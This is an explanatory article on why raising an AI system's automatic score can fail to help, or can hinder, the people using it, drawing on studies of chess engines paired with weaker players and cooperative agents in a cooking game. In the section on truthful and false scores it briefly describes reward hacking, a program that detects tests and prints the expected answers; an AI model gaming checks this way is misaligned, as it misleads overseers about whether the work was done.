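# How optimising an automatic score can make AI output harder for people to use

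## What an automatic score measures and what a person needs

An automatic metric, or score, is a number that a computer can calculate for an AI system's output without anyone using that output. Common examples are the share of tests a piece of code passes, the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly, and the points an agent earns in a game. Developers rely on such numbers largely because they are cheaper than studies with people, which need recruits, supervision and often ethics approval. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) gives that expense as one reason why most benchmarks test AI systems alone.

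Scores are also used in training. Optimising a system means adjusting it, usually in many small steps, to raise its score. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways of producing that reward for language models. In the first, people compare answers, and developers fit a "reward model" that predicts these comparisons, then use its predictions as the reward when training the language model. In the second, a checker decides whether a result is right without human judgement, which is often possible in mathematics and programming. A reward model's rating still counts as an automatic score here, because no person is using the answer when the program rates it.

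Agents that play games often learn by self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. This gives the agent endless practice, but only with partners that act much as it does.

Users care about the team outcome, which is what a person and an AI system achieve together, taking into account the person's time and errors. Measuring it requires interactive evaluation, in which people do a task with the system while researchers record the process and the result. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied four language models of the time and found that optimising non-interactive performance does not always improve interactive performance.

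### A simple model

Suppose that an AI system produces an output y, which might be a chess move, a paragraph of advice or a block of code. A metric gives it the score m(y). Somebody then does something with it; call that next step h, and call the worth of the result U(y,h). People differ in what they do next, so the useful quantity is an average over the possible steps, written E. Subtracting c(y), the cost of reading and checking the output, leaves its value to the person:

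V(y) = E[U(y,h)] − c(y)

Many metrics amount to U(y,h) with h set to its best possible value and the cost set to zero. An output that scores highest on such a metric is locally optimal, meaning it is the best choice at that step if whoever acts next behaves as assumed in the metric.

A metric that assumes the person will continue an output perfectly can give a higher score to the output that is worth less to them on average. In an invented example, output A is worth 100 and output B is worth 80 if the person continues them correctly, and either is worth nothing otherwise. The metric therefore scores A at 100 and B at 80. But the person continues A correctly half the time and B 90% of the time, so they get an average of 50 from A and 72 from B. A would be the better choice only if the person continued it correctly more than 72% of the time.

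The effort of reading and checking the output also has to be subtracted, in the same units. If A takes 15 points of effort and B takes 3, their values fall to 35 and 69, and A needs a success rate above 84% to be worth more than B. If A takes over 28 points more effort than B, even a person who never fails with A does better with B.

A gap between score and value is harmless when it is the same size for every output, because the ranking doesn't change. In the example, before deducting anything for reading, the gap is 50 points for A and 8 for B. The ranking also depends on the user. An expert who continues A correctly nine times in ten gets 90 points from it and should choose it.

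Some methods optimise V directly. Strong chess engines suggest moves that weaker players cannot follow up, so *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) introduces a program called the "expector". One version computes E[U(y,h)] almost literally. For each option, it averages the probability of winning over the moves a weaker partner is likely to make, then picks the option with the highest average. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) describes a similar change for classifiers, training them to maximise the expected value of the team's decision instead of accuracy alone. Both approaches need an estimate of h. A human model, a program that imitates human choices, can supply one cheaply, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that current imitations based on language models probably understate fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. They would use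 these imitations for early screening and keep real participants for systems close to release.

### How much of a gain reaches people

Transfer is the extent to which a gain on an automatic metric appears as a gain in the team outcome. It can be full, partial or absent. In a reversal, the system with the higher score gives the worse team outcome. The invented example can produce all of these. If a developer replaces a system that outputs B with one that outputs A, the score rises by 20 whoever the user is. But if we ignore the time and effort of reading, the effect on the user depends on how often that user can continue A.

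| Chance of continuing A correctly | Change in score | Change for the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | +20 | +20 | Full transfer |
| 80% | +20 | +8 | Partial transfer |
| 72% | +20 | 0 | Absent transfer |
| 50% | +20 | −22 | Reversal |

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and then others with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, GPT-4o got 71% right, Llama 39% and people 55.5%. After adjusting for question difficulty and user ability, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The models' own scores differed by 32 points, but the gains for their users differed by only about 8. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the difference between the models carried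 over to users, but the uncertainty ranges of the two gains overlap, so the true share could be close to zero.

The smaller model is the more surprising case because it helped people even though it scored below the average person, so copying its answers cannot explain the improvement. Riedl and Weidmann also found improvement on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which suggests that people gained something from the exchange besides a finished answer. In the terms of the model, h accounted for much of the improvement.

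*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a broader comparison of 19 models, points to the same conclusion. General capability predicts much of a model's performance as a teammate, but models with nearly equal capability scores differ by up to 11 points in teamwork. This is weaker evidence about people because the paper scores teamwork automatically.

### Where the gap comes from

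An agent that plans for an ideal partner can do badly with a human one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game in which an agent and a human move in turn and share the payoff. The agent goes left because the best possible payoff there is 8, but the human then takes the wrong branch and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game. In a competitive version, the agent plans for a perfect opponent, against whom it would get 3, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why agents trained without humans could still beat experts at games such as Go, and why that success is a poor guide to cooperation.

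**Qualities that the score omits.** A score for correct answers can leave out clarity. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, and an AI whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase something that the objective does count.

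The theorem depends on that competition. When clarity doesn't lower the score, training doesn't systematically reduce it, though it may drift. An experiment by Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, covers both situations. They used RL to train a small language model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, most of which had a longer and a shorter correct form, such as one with an optional "that" and one without. When the reward ignored length and nothing kept the model close to its original behaviour, repeated runs ranged from never choosing the short form to always choosing it. With any length penalty, every run ended up choosing the short form almost always. Human writers use both forms, and are more likely to keep the "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

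The habit also spread to other phrases with an optional "that" which had not appeared in training. It spread much less to unrelated constructions, reaching only one of the four that Clark and colleagues tried. Dropping "that" matters little in itself, but the experiment shows that pressure for brevity can change wording while the answers remain correct. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests something compatible about larger models. Differences in legibility, meaning how easily a reader with limited time can follow and check an output, seem to be mostly by-products of training in today's reasoning models, since developers have seldom made legibility a target.

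In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers complete short tasks with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and then label recordings of what they had been doing. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, including writing new code. The usual measures, such as the share of suggestions accepted, miss much of this checking time because programmers often accept a suggestion first and examine it afterwards.

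The extra effort also grows with the number of readers. An author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers. If a document takes each of fifty careful readers ten extra minutes, together they spend more than eight extra hours on it.

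A better model reduces checking, though by less than its accuracy figures might suggest. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) models a worker who knows the AI's error rate q and checks its output for as long as checking is worthwhile. Let κ be the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is present, R the minutes needed to repair it, and D the minutes lost if it gets through. The worker should check for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(D − R) is the error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile. With Lijo's illustrative values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, q† is about 0.85%. Cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% then reduces checking from about 12 minutes to under one. This saves the worker time, but the share of finished work that contains an error stays at about 0.85%, because the worker checks less as the AI improves.

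These are predictions from a model, and Lijo tested two of them, using only AI reviewers. The reviewers checked more when told of a higher error rate, but they switched abruptly between checking and not checking, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change.

### Truthful scores and false ones

These cases differ from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a loophole in the scorer. A program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers has a false score, because it does not do the job the tests are meant to check. In the invented example, by contrast, output A is worth 100 to anyone who continues it correctly. The sentences in the length-penalty experiment did express the events. Code can pass a sound set of tests even though a project's maintainers would decline to merge it.

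The two problems need different remedies. A stricter scorer, or a second one that checks for cheating, can catch the program that prints expected answers. Neither would change the ranking of A and B, because the metric's measurements are already accurate. Fixing that ranking takes information about what the person is likely to do next and how much effort the reading takes. The two problems can occur together, and false results are more likely to go unnoticed when the output is hard to check.

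### No gain, harm and cause

Whether people do worse depends on the baseline. In the invented example, the user gets 50 from A and 72 from B, so switching from B to A hurts. But if the user would get only 40 without AI, A still helps. A more demanding baseline is what the person or the AI achieves alone, whichever is better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a team's gross gain as the amount by which it beats this baseline, then weighs the costs of the interaction against that gain, much as the model here subtracts c(y).

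*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, shows that a model can produce output quickly yet save an expert little time, or even slow the expert down. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at it. GPT-4o produced its output 327 times as fast as an expert, and GPT-5 90 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that if the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt falls short, the speedup drops to 1.12 times for GPT-5 and 1.02 for o4-mini, which is in effect no gain. For GPT-4o it is 0.87, so the expert would have finished sooner without it.

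So the model that led on raw speed came last once the expert's time was counted. The quality score, meaning how often graders rated the model's work above the human's, put the models in the right order, so it matters a good deal which score a developer optimises. These figures come from a formula, not from watching experts work with the models. The formula probably underestimates how much the models help, since people get better at prompting and reviewing, but it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. All of the models are now old, but better models would not by themselves remove the limit set by review time. With 109 minutes of review for a 404-minute task, even a flawless and instant model would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast.

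None of these figures shows that optimising a score caused the gap. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B differ in size, maker and training data, and any of these could affect how well people work with them. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to test people on systems that differ only in what developers optimised or how hard they optimised it. In the length-penalty experiment, Clark and colleagues varied only the penalty, so they can attribute the change in wording to it, but they did not test whether readers understood the result less well. They also found that nine recent commercial and open models use rare word sequences more often than human writers do, and more often give lifeless subjects verbs that normally take living ones. Both features tend to slow readers down, but the researchers could not identify their cause because they could not observe those models during training. Newer models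 do not always show more of these features. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of such features.

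## Chess engines paired with weaker players

By 2005 chess engines had surpassed every human player, and many people now use them to choose and check moves. An engine rates how far ahead one side is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. It calculates this rating as if both sides will go on to play the best moves it could find, a sequence called the principal variation. In the simple model, this means the engine sets h to its best possible value, which a weaker player may not reach.

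*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) estimates how soon such sequences become too hard for a player to find. The paper assumes that a player picks the better of the top two moves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)). Δ is the difference between the two moves in centipawns, and Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference the player can see, set at 100 for beginners and 10 for experts. If the difference is 50 at every step, a beginner finds the best move 62% of the time and an expert over 99%. Looking four moves ahead takes eight such choices, because the player must also foresee the opponent's replies. The beginner gets all eight right about 2% of the time and the expert about 95%.

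Barthelemy ran this calculation on about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. A beginner's estimated chance of following the engine's line for eight half-moves was typically 1 to 2%. This estimate follows from an assumed rule, and no beginners played these positions.

### Maia, an engine that predicts human moves

Weakening a strong engine is not enough to produce a good human model. The University of Toronto CSSLab tried it with Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, by limiting how many moves ahead it could search. The limited versions matched the moves of human players only 35 to 40% of the time. Even the version that looked one move ahead predicted players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100. (These are Elo ratings, which run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans.)

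In 2020 the lab introduced Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela learns from self-play, and its training favours moves that win, whereas Maia learns from human games. Maia's network gives every legal move in a position a probability, and training raises the probability of the move the human played. If most players at some level would leave a knight where the opponent can take it, the correct output for Maia at that level is the move that loses the knight.

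The lab trained nine versions of Maia, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Each version was most accurate at a different rating, and the best matched over 52% of players' moves. When a player made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. An engine can plan around a weaker partner's mistakes only if they are predictable.

Later versions of Maia have the same aim. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's aim as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) reports that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia matches 51.6%. The same network design added over 100 Elo points to Leela's playing strength, so it can be used either to imitate people or to play stronger chess, depending on the games and targets used in training. *Temporal Conditioning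 for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) presents a model that also takes account of the players' clocks. It predicts human moves more accurately than Maia-3, by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when a player is nearly out of time.

### Two forms of team chess

Hamade and colleagues used Maia 1100 as the weak partner. It imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess, an online chess site. The standard engine was a small version of Leela with a strength of about 3050. Each side consisted of a strong engine and a copy of Maia, and games followed one of two sets of rules.

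In the "stochastic tag team", a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong engine or Maia makes it, and the two can't consult. Maia may therefore have to play the next move in a brilliant but delicate attack that the strong engine set up.

In "hand and brain", which people also play, the strong engine is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the hand and chooses which knight to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays brain for a less skilled partner, he often picks weaker moves that suit his partner better.

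Hamade and colleagues built three engines for these games. The simplest, called "tree", adds search to Maia. The search explores many possible continuations, spends more time on the promising ones and compares the results. Leela uses a network trained for strength to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Tree uses Maia's network for both, so the continuations consist mostly of moves that a player rated 1100 might make. Tree doesn't account for the coin tosses, and in hand and brain it announces the type of piece that its chosen move would use.

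The expector looks only a short way ahead but simulates the rules of the game. In the tag team it takes five candidate moves and works through the following steps for each:

1. It lists the four equally likely results of the next two coin tosses, which determine who makes the opponents' reply and who moves next for its own side.
2. It plays out those two half-moves for each result, using models of the other three players.
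3. It runs a short Leela search to estimate the chance of winning from each resulting position.
4. It averages the four estimates.

The expector then plays the candidate with the highest average. In the hand-and-brain version described earlier, the options are types of piece, and the expector averages over up to three likely Maia moves for each. It needs no training, but it is slow and requires a model of every player.

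To build the "attuned" engine, Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 games in which teams of Leela and Maia played each other under the team rules. They then trained Leela's network further on those games so that its evaluations would account for Maia making some of the moves. Carroll and colleagues had earlier trained an agent with a human model in a cooking game.

### Strength given up for compatibility

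The table shows win percentages, counting a draw as half a win. In the team games, the opponents were always Leela and Maia, so an engine that partnered Maia as well as Leela does would score 50%.

| Strong engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 (tag-team version) |
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
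| Maia 1100 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

Leela scored 86% against the expector in ordinary chess, a lead of roughly 300 Elo points. When each was paired with Maia, Leela's team scored only 33.5%. This is a reversal as defined earlier, at least for teams of programs. The reversal was more extreme for Tree, which scored almost nothing against Leela in ordinary chess but whose team beat Leela's in both team games.

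Weaker engines don't necessarily do better than Leela with the same partner, so Leela's strength alone doesn't explain its results. Maia is as similar to its partner as an engine can be, but it did very badly in the strong engine's place (bottom row).

Designers can partly choose how much strength to give up. Hamade and colleagues trained another attuned engine on more games, using only Leela's moves and not Maia's. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, far more than the standard attuned engine, but its tag-team score fell from 55% to 52%.

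### How the compatible engines won

In hand and brain, the brain may name a piece with a strong move in mind, but the hand can play a different move with that piece. If Leela intends a knight move when Maia would have moved a bishop, Maia has to switch to a knight and may choose the wrong knight move. Maia played the intended move on 64% of turns with Leela as the brain and on 76% with tree. The rate was higher with tree mainly because tree more often chose the move that Maia would have played anyway. When Maia switched pieces and then played a move the brain hadn't intended, its side's chance of winning ended up about 2 percentage points lower than if the brain had not interfered.

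In the tag team, the expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 points of winning probability, as judged by Leela, compared with 1.16 for Leela's own moves. But the expector's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner. The expector's moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's on average, but its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner.

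Part of that gain came from setting traps for the opposing team's Maia, by leaving it in positions where it was likely to blunder. Hamade and colleagues separated this effect from help given to the partner by testing modified expectors. A version that could only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that could only help its partner scored 57%. The 57% figure is the better guide to situations outside competitive games, where an AI system helping a person has no weak opponent to exploit. The attuned engine set some traps but gave its partner no measurable immediate help, so the label "compatible" slightly overstates what it did, although it may have steered games towards positions that suited Maia in the longer run.

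### Partners that the engines were not built for

The advantage also depended on building the engine around the right partner. When paired with Maia 1900, the expector built around Maia 1900 scored 65.5%, but the one built around Maia 1100 scored only 53%. Tree built around Maia 1100 lost to Leela when paired with Maia 1900, scoring 41.5%. Hamade and colleagues suggest that engines built for the weaker partner take more risks to exploit weak play, and that these risks backfire when the other players are better.

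The researchers also tested the expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players. The expector used the general version of Maia closest to each player's rating as its guide. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela when paired with 18 of the 23 models. Equally weak partners can make quite different mistakes, and the expector built for Maia scored only 44% when paired with a weakened Stockfish that played at the same strength as Maia 1100.

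All of the partners in these experiments were programs, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work. The headline score of 66.5% comes from an especially favourable case, where the expector's model of its partner was an exact copy of the partner. The score dropped to 53.3% with models of individual players as partners, which gives some idea of how much a good but imperfect model of the partner lowers the score. Unlike these programs, real people can learn a partner's habits over several games.

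Team play may also lead Maia into positions that rarely occur in the human games it learned from. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for evidence of this in teams of Maia and Leela. Maia still favoured captures, checks and castling more than Leela did, as human players tend to, but it showed no sign of the human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

### Tests with people

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 players from a chess club to team up with a version of Maia set at 1500 and play hand and brain against a computer opponent near each player's own rating. The players chose before each turn whether to be the hand or the brain. The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, but the players rated their satisfaction with the partnership at only 2.7 out of 6 and their trust in Maia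 at 3.

Some players changed their behaviour because of what they thought of their partner. One took the role of brain to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Two suspected that the AI was playing badly on purpose. The weak partners in Hamade and colleagues' experiments never reacted like this, because Maia chooses its moves without forming any view of its teammate. The study also shows that an engine that imitates human moves can still puzzle its human partners. It did not compare that engine with Leela or with a partner-aware engine, so it doesn't show which of them people would do best with. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested a human-like engine called Allie in 7,483 games with 2,412 people, but they played against Allie rather than alongside it.

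*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tests the expector's basic idea with people most directly. Let Q*(s,a) be the expected result of playing move a in position s if play then continues perfectly, and Q^H(s,a) the expected result if a person of a given rating continues. Stockfish looks for the move with the highest Q*. The paper's method, "Valuemax", looks for the move with the highest Q^H, as estimated by a network trained on 256 million positions from human games. If an assistant may replace only one move in a game, the Valuemax move is by definition the best choice, provided the estimate is right.

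In simulations with 500,000 positions, players rated 800 had a win rate over 2 percentage points higher when Valuemax chose a single move for them than when Stockfish did. For players rated 2400, the advantage was about 0.3 points. Detecting such small effects with people could take tens of thousands of games, so Narayanan and colleagues picked 100 positions where their model predicted that Valuemax's move would be at least 20 points better than both Stockfish's move and typical human play.

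Twenty people then played 30 games each. Each game began just after one of three moves: the one a human had played, Stockfish's choice or Valuemax's choice. The participant then played on alone against a model of a human player. Participants rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's move than after either alternative. Those at the lowest level gained more than 35 points over Stockfish's move. The strongest players did no better or worse after Valuemax's move than after Stockfish's, although the model had predicted a difference.

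This reversal occurred with real people, and its cause is unusually clear because the games differed only in how the starting move had been chosen. The size of the effect is less clear. Narayanan and colleagues selected positions where they expected a large gap, and the simulations suggest that the gap would be a couple of points or less in an average position. Selecting positions by their predicted gap also favours those where the prediction is too high, which might explain why the gap disappeared for the strongest players. Participants started playing after the move had been made, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have accepted it as advice.

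Stockfish's moves also became more useful when the assistant stepped in more often. In simulated full games, Valuemax was the better assistant for players rated 800 when it replaced up to half of their moves, but for players rated 2400 only when it replaced up to about one move in twenty. Above those rates, Stockfish was better. The more moves a strong engine makes, the closer the rest of the game comes to the perfect play on which its evaluations are based.

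## Agents trained with copies of themselves in a cooking game

The strong chess engines lost value because their partners made mistakes. In the two small games from Carroll and colleagues, the agent likewise assumes that the human will play perfectly. If the human is an opponent, mistakes can only raise the agent's payoff above what it expects, but if the human is a partner who shares the payoff, mistakes can only lower it.

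Self-play builds in the same assumption implicitly. The agent trains with a copy of itself that always does its half of the plan, so the agent learns to value moves that work only if the partner does its half. To find out how much this matters, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen.

### The kitchens and the cooks

Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. The five kitchens make different demands:

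- In Cramped Room, the cooks share a small space and easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs, so they do best by dividing the work accordingly.
- In Coordination Ring, they have to travel around a loop without blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, a good team passes onions across the central counter, which isn't obvious, instead of carrying them around it.

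Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by self-play and another in a population of three, where training regularly replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best that had slightly different settings. They also wrote a planner that works out a near-optimal plan for both cooks, takes the first step, then replans based on what its partner did.

None of these agents had any information about people. To train one that did, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen. They used the recordings to build models of human players by behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a classification problem. As with Maia in chess, a neural network learns to predict what the person did, here from a description of the kitchen that includes details such as where the other cook and the nearest onion are. The cloned cooks sometimes walked into each other indefinitely,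 so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

Each kitchen had two cloned models, built from separate halves of the recordings. The human-aware agent trained by RL with one model as its partner, and the other stood in for a human in tests. In most kitchens, the agent had to start with self-play and switch gradually to the human model, because agents that began with a competent human model tended to let it do all the work.

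### Scores with copies, with the stand-in and with people

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with their own copies. When paired with the stand-in, they scored much lower and struggled to match a cloned model playing in their place. The human-aware agent did much better with the stand-in.

Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the stand-in is a worse cook than a copy of the agent. To measure how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the stand-in itself. This agent scored less than a self-play pair, but well above the self-play agent playing with the stand-in. A better training partner could close the gap between these two agents, and the human-aware agent closed much of it.

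Planning gave less consistent results. In the two kitchens where the computation was feasible, the planner did better with its own copy than the self-play agent had, but did badly with the stand-in, partly because it expected its partner to move faster. A planner with an exact model of the stand-in did much better, but an exact model is available only when the partner is a program, so this result doesn't apply to play with people. A planner that used the other cloned model could do worse than the one with no human model. None of the cooks in these tests varied their moves at random, so two that got stuck could repeat the same moves until the end of the game and score little or nothing. Some randomness might have helped them get unstuck in some of those games.

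For the test with real people, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in the others. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant, but the pattern was weaker than with the stand-in. The researchers had excluded 41 games from this analysis, including many in which participants toyed with the agent by getting in its way. When they analysed all the data, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance.

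One likely reason for the weaker pattern is that people adapt, which the cloned models can't do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even if someone was standing in it, and participants learned to stand elsewhere. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The team's score recovers in such cases only because the person adjusts, and it doesn't measure that effort. Another likely reason is that the human-aware agent relied on cloned models that imitated people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

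The self-play and human-aware agents used the same learning algorithm and network design, and differed mainly in their training partner. This makes the cause of their different results clearer than in comparisons of commercial models, but doesn't show why the human-aware agent's partner helped. Models cloned from human play act more randomly than a copy of the agent does, so perhaps the agent benefited from variety and the human data hardly mattered. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population training hadn't helped, but a population of three is a weak test. Most later work has focused on varying the training partners.

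### Routines that only a copy knows

In the game trees, the failures come from human error, but self-play agents also fail with partners as skilled as themselves. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents by each of several methods, starting from different random settings. They then scored each agent with a copy of itself and with the other agents trained by the same method. In each table cell, the first number is the score with a copy and the second is the score with the others.

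| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

In Coordination Ring, the cooks can move in either direction as long as they both choose the same one. Self-play settles on a direction more or less by chance, and after that neither copy gains by switching. Researchers call this kind of arbitrary routine a convention. Secret hint codes in the card game Hanabi and drifting language between chatbots have a similar origin. The number of possible conventions grows quickly. Kang and colleagues also tested a task in which four agents must reach four different destinations. They can divide the destinations among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play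 agents scored 990 with their copies and 77 with other agents.

A developer who chose between the first two methods by how well agents scored with copies of themselves would pick self-play every time and get the worse partner. So far, this result applies only to play among programs.

### More varied partners

Fictitious co-play (FCP), shown in the middle column of the table, uses no human data. Developers train several self-play agents from different starting points, keep earlier versions of each as less skilled partners, and then train a new agent to play with the whole group.

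These partners differ in routine and skill, but they have all learned to maximise the game's score, and people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen that serves onion and tomato soup, with the tomatoes further away. FCP's training partners all learned to make onion soup, so if a person starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent adds onions and ruins it. The paper's method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), uses training partners that also have private rewards for events such as picking up a particular ingredient. When paired with a simple program that only put tomatoes in pots, the HSP agent scored 278, while agents trained by three other methods scored between 16 and 23.

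The differences between agents were smaller with human partners. Yu and colleagues had 60 volunteers play with the agents and try to score as high as possible. The HSP agent did clearly better in a new kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order, where it scored 383 against 317 to 324 for the others. It also did better in Counter Circuit, but not in Asymmetric Advantages or Coordination Ring. The gain in Counter Circuit had not appeared in tests with cloned human models, where HSP scored about the same as its closest rival, MEP. MEP rewards training partners for behaving differently from one another. Yu and colleagues found that the cloned models covered only a narrow part of the paths people take.

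Two cooks can also take different paths and still work well with the same partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore count a convention as new only if it works badly with those already found. They train each new partner to score well with its own copy and badly with earlier partners. A cook could meet this objective in a useless way by leaving a plate in an odd place as a signal, then sabotaging the game if its partner doesn't pick the plate up. To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues added games that start with a mixture of partners' moves and switch without warning to ordinary self-play, so that sabotage would hurt the cook's own score.

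Twenty-five people played Coordination Ring with the resulting agent, CoMeDi. Teams averaged 3.68 with CoMeDi, 2.48 with a version that lacked the protection against sabotage, and 2.08 with a plain self-play agent. With an expert human partner, the average was 3.25. Participants complained that the self-play agent blocked them or stood idle. Twenty of the 25 mostly followed the same convention as that agent, but nobody followed it all the time. So an agent can happen to learn the most common human routine and still be a poor partner, because it can't cope when people depart from that routine.

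State blocking, Kang and colleagues' method, creates variety more efficiently. During training, the partner loses points for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular spot, and has to find another way to deliver the soup. The method gradually stops blocking situations that the task requires, such as picking up a dish. In one-minute games with 40 people, the agent trained this way had the highest scores in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. It also came first when paired with models of human players, so the simulated and human results agree in this case.

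### More varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to cope with many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. Its agent, CEC, trained only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. An agent that sees only one kitchen can memorise "go to the third square and interact", which is useless in the next kitchen. CEC therefore had to learn habits that work more widely, and these seem to have included getting out of the other cook's way.

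Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, half to play in the Counter Circuit kitchen and half in Coordination Ring. CEC had never trained in either kitchen, yet it scored significantly higher with people than an FCP agent that had. Much of the problem therefore comes from limiting self-play to a single kitchen.

With human partners, however, CEC scored lower than E3T, a variant of self-play that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. CEC had scored higher than E3T with unfamiliar AI partners. Participants still rated CEC better than E3T, and CEC collided with them less. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC loses points because it gives way even when the person's plan is poor.

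Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They first trained a group of self-play agents across many kitchens and kept less-trained versions of each. They then trained a new agent, CECP, with this group, also across many kitchens. CECP also had to predict how the kitchen would look one step later, which is hard to do without anticipating what the partner will do.

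The researchers assigned 73 people to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. CECP achieved significantly higher average scores than each of the other five, which included FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and CEC. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. CECP had not trained in the kitchens used in the test, while all the other agents except CEC had.

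This is good evidence that the combination helps people, but the study left out E3T, which had outscored CEC with human partners a year earlier. Participants also played only with the complete version of CECP. Removing the prediction task lowered scores with AI partners, but nobody has tested whether it does the same with human partners.

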